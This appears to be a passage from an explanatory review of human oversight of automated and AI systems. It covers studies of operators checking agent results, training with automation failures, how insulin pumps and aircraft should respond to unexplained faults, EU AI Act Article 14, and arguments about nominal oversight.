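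The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 15 of 23 when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks varied between formats, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable.

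For the third study, the researchers built an improved checklist with links to the evidence. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. They were also more confident in the wrong results they accepted, by about 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, but the checklist's design may explain the results. It gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent had recorded meeting it, even if that record was wrong. This made the agent's account easier to read but added no independent evidence.

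Collecting more evidence helps operators only if it is the right evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised programming agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. A patient who studies a pump's log for signs of a blocked tube is also checking the wrong evidence. The participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot.

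### Training with failures

Training can teach an operator what a particular fault looks like, or build a habit of checking the automation. Only the habit is likely to help with a fault that nobody has thought of.

In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though the researchers warned that this might not prevent every wrong decision. The result fits the 1993 experiment, in which people caught more of the problems the automation missed when its reliability kept changing. The 2008 study was small, and it did not show whether practice with one kind of failure helps people detect a different kind months later.

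Practice can also make people less flexible. *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005) found that training on a simulated control panel left people poorly prepared for the loss of an instrument, even though the panel had a backup source of information. A pump user who has always relied on the sensor may be slow to do a finger-prick test for the same reason. Training should therefore include practice with the backup as well as the usual routine.

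People may also need practice before a display helps them. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad in the last block of missions but made no difference in the first. A short test of a new display could therefore miss its benefit.

### When a monitor finds an unexplained change

A detector like those of Maity and colleagues can find that glucose no longer responds normally to insulin without identifying the cause. The system then has to warn the patient, switch to a simpler mode or stop. The same choice arises in an aircraft, but the consequences differ.

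| Response | Insulin pump | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Warn and carry on | The patient can check the tube, but may sleep through the warning | The crew can investigate, but the automation may be acting on false data |
| Switch to a simpler mode | A fixed background rate ignores a faulty sensor, but doesn't clear a blocked tube | Basic control needs fewer sensors, but the crew must know what it has lost |
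| Stop the automation | This limits further insulin if glucose is low, but is dangerous if it stays high | The aircraft is still flying, so someone must take control at once |

These comparisons follow from how the two systems work, not from trials. They suggest choosing the response that does the least harm under every cause the monitor can't rule out. If glucose is high, that means replacing the tube rather than stopping insulin. If glucose is low and falling, suspending insulin is sensible whatever the cause, but the patient still needs carbohydrate.

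An alert should therefore do more than warn that something is wrong. The patient needs to know what has changed, what the pump is doing about it, and which check is safe to do first. A pilot with conflicting airspeed readings needs to know which functions have disconnected and how to keep the aircraft stable before seeing any list of possible causes.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give the example of an air traffic controller who can't understand a machine's advice in time and may start to ignore it, or follow it without understanding it. They suggest warning operators when a system nears the edge of the conditions its designers planned for, but acknowledge that this edge can be hard to detect. They also caution against output that keeps changing in response to small changes in the data.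 A pump alert could avoid this by starting at one level and clearing only at a distinctly lower one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

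These duties do not apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date is for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and would apply to an insulin pump if its controller counts as a high-risk AI system. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

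Parts of Article 14 are difficult to meet however hard the overseer tries. Providers can't explain limits they haven't discovered, and some anomalies leave the signals unchanged, so the overseer can't detect them. Telling people about automation bias doesn't guarantee that they will resist it. The pilots who shut down an engine had said beforehand that they would not. For an insulin pump, a "safe state" can mean stopping insulin at one moment and continuing it at another.

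The wording makes some allowance for this, because it requires providers to enable oversight as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and doesn't require overseers to catch every fault. But a provider could supply a manual, a clear display and a stop button without knowing whether anyone using them detects more errors. *Looks Fine to Me* shows why users' activity or confidence wouldn't be enough to establish this.

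People may also be unsure what overseeing a system involves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading the tests themselves and comparing marks. This gives them independent evidence, but it means the AI saves them little work. Some proposed concentrating on cases where they expected the AI to do badly, such as unusual answers. That is more practical if they know where the AI is weak.

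### The case for human oversight

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people can respond to features of a situation that no designer could write down as rules. In their example, an AI flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon and does nothing, whereas a weapon that selected and attacked targets by itself might already have fired.

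The example supports pausing before an irreversible action, and it shows that a person can contribute something the machine lacks. But it depends on the guard noticing the mistake. In the drone study, five of seven experienced people accepted that an object was a person despite having a video feed. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that people in or on the loop may lack the understanding, time or mental capacity to intervene.

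Wilson and colleagues go further, arguing that human oversight can be nominal. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding a person improves its decisions. Oversight may still be useful, because a person who lowers average accuracy might prevent a few disasters.

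Wilson and colleagues also point to a legal incentive to add a person who does very little. Some rights under the EU's data protection law, including a right to an explanation, apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a bank's employee approves every refusal that an AI recommends, the bank may argue that the decisions were not solely automated. A rejected applicant could then lose these rights even though nobody really reviewed the decision.
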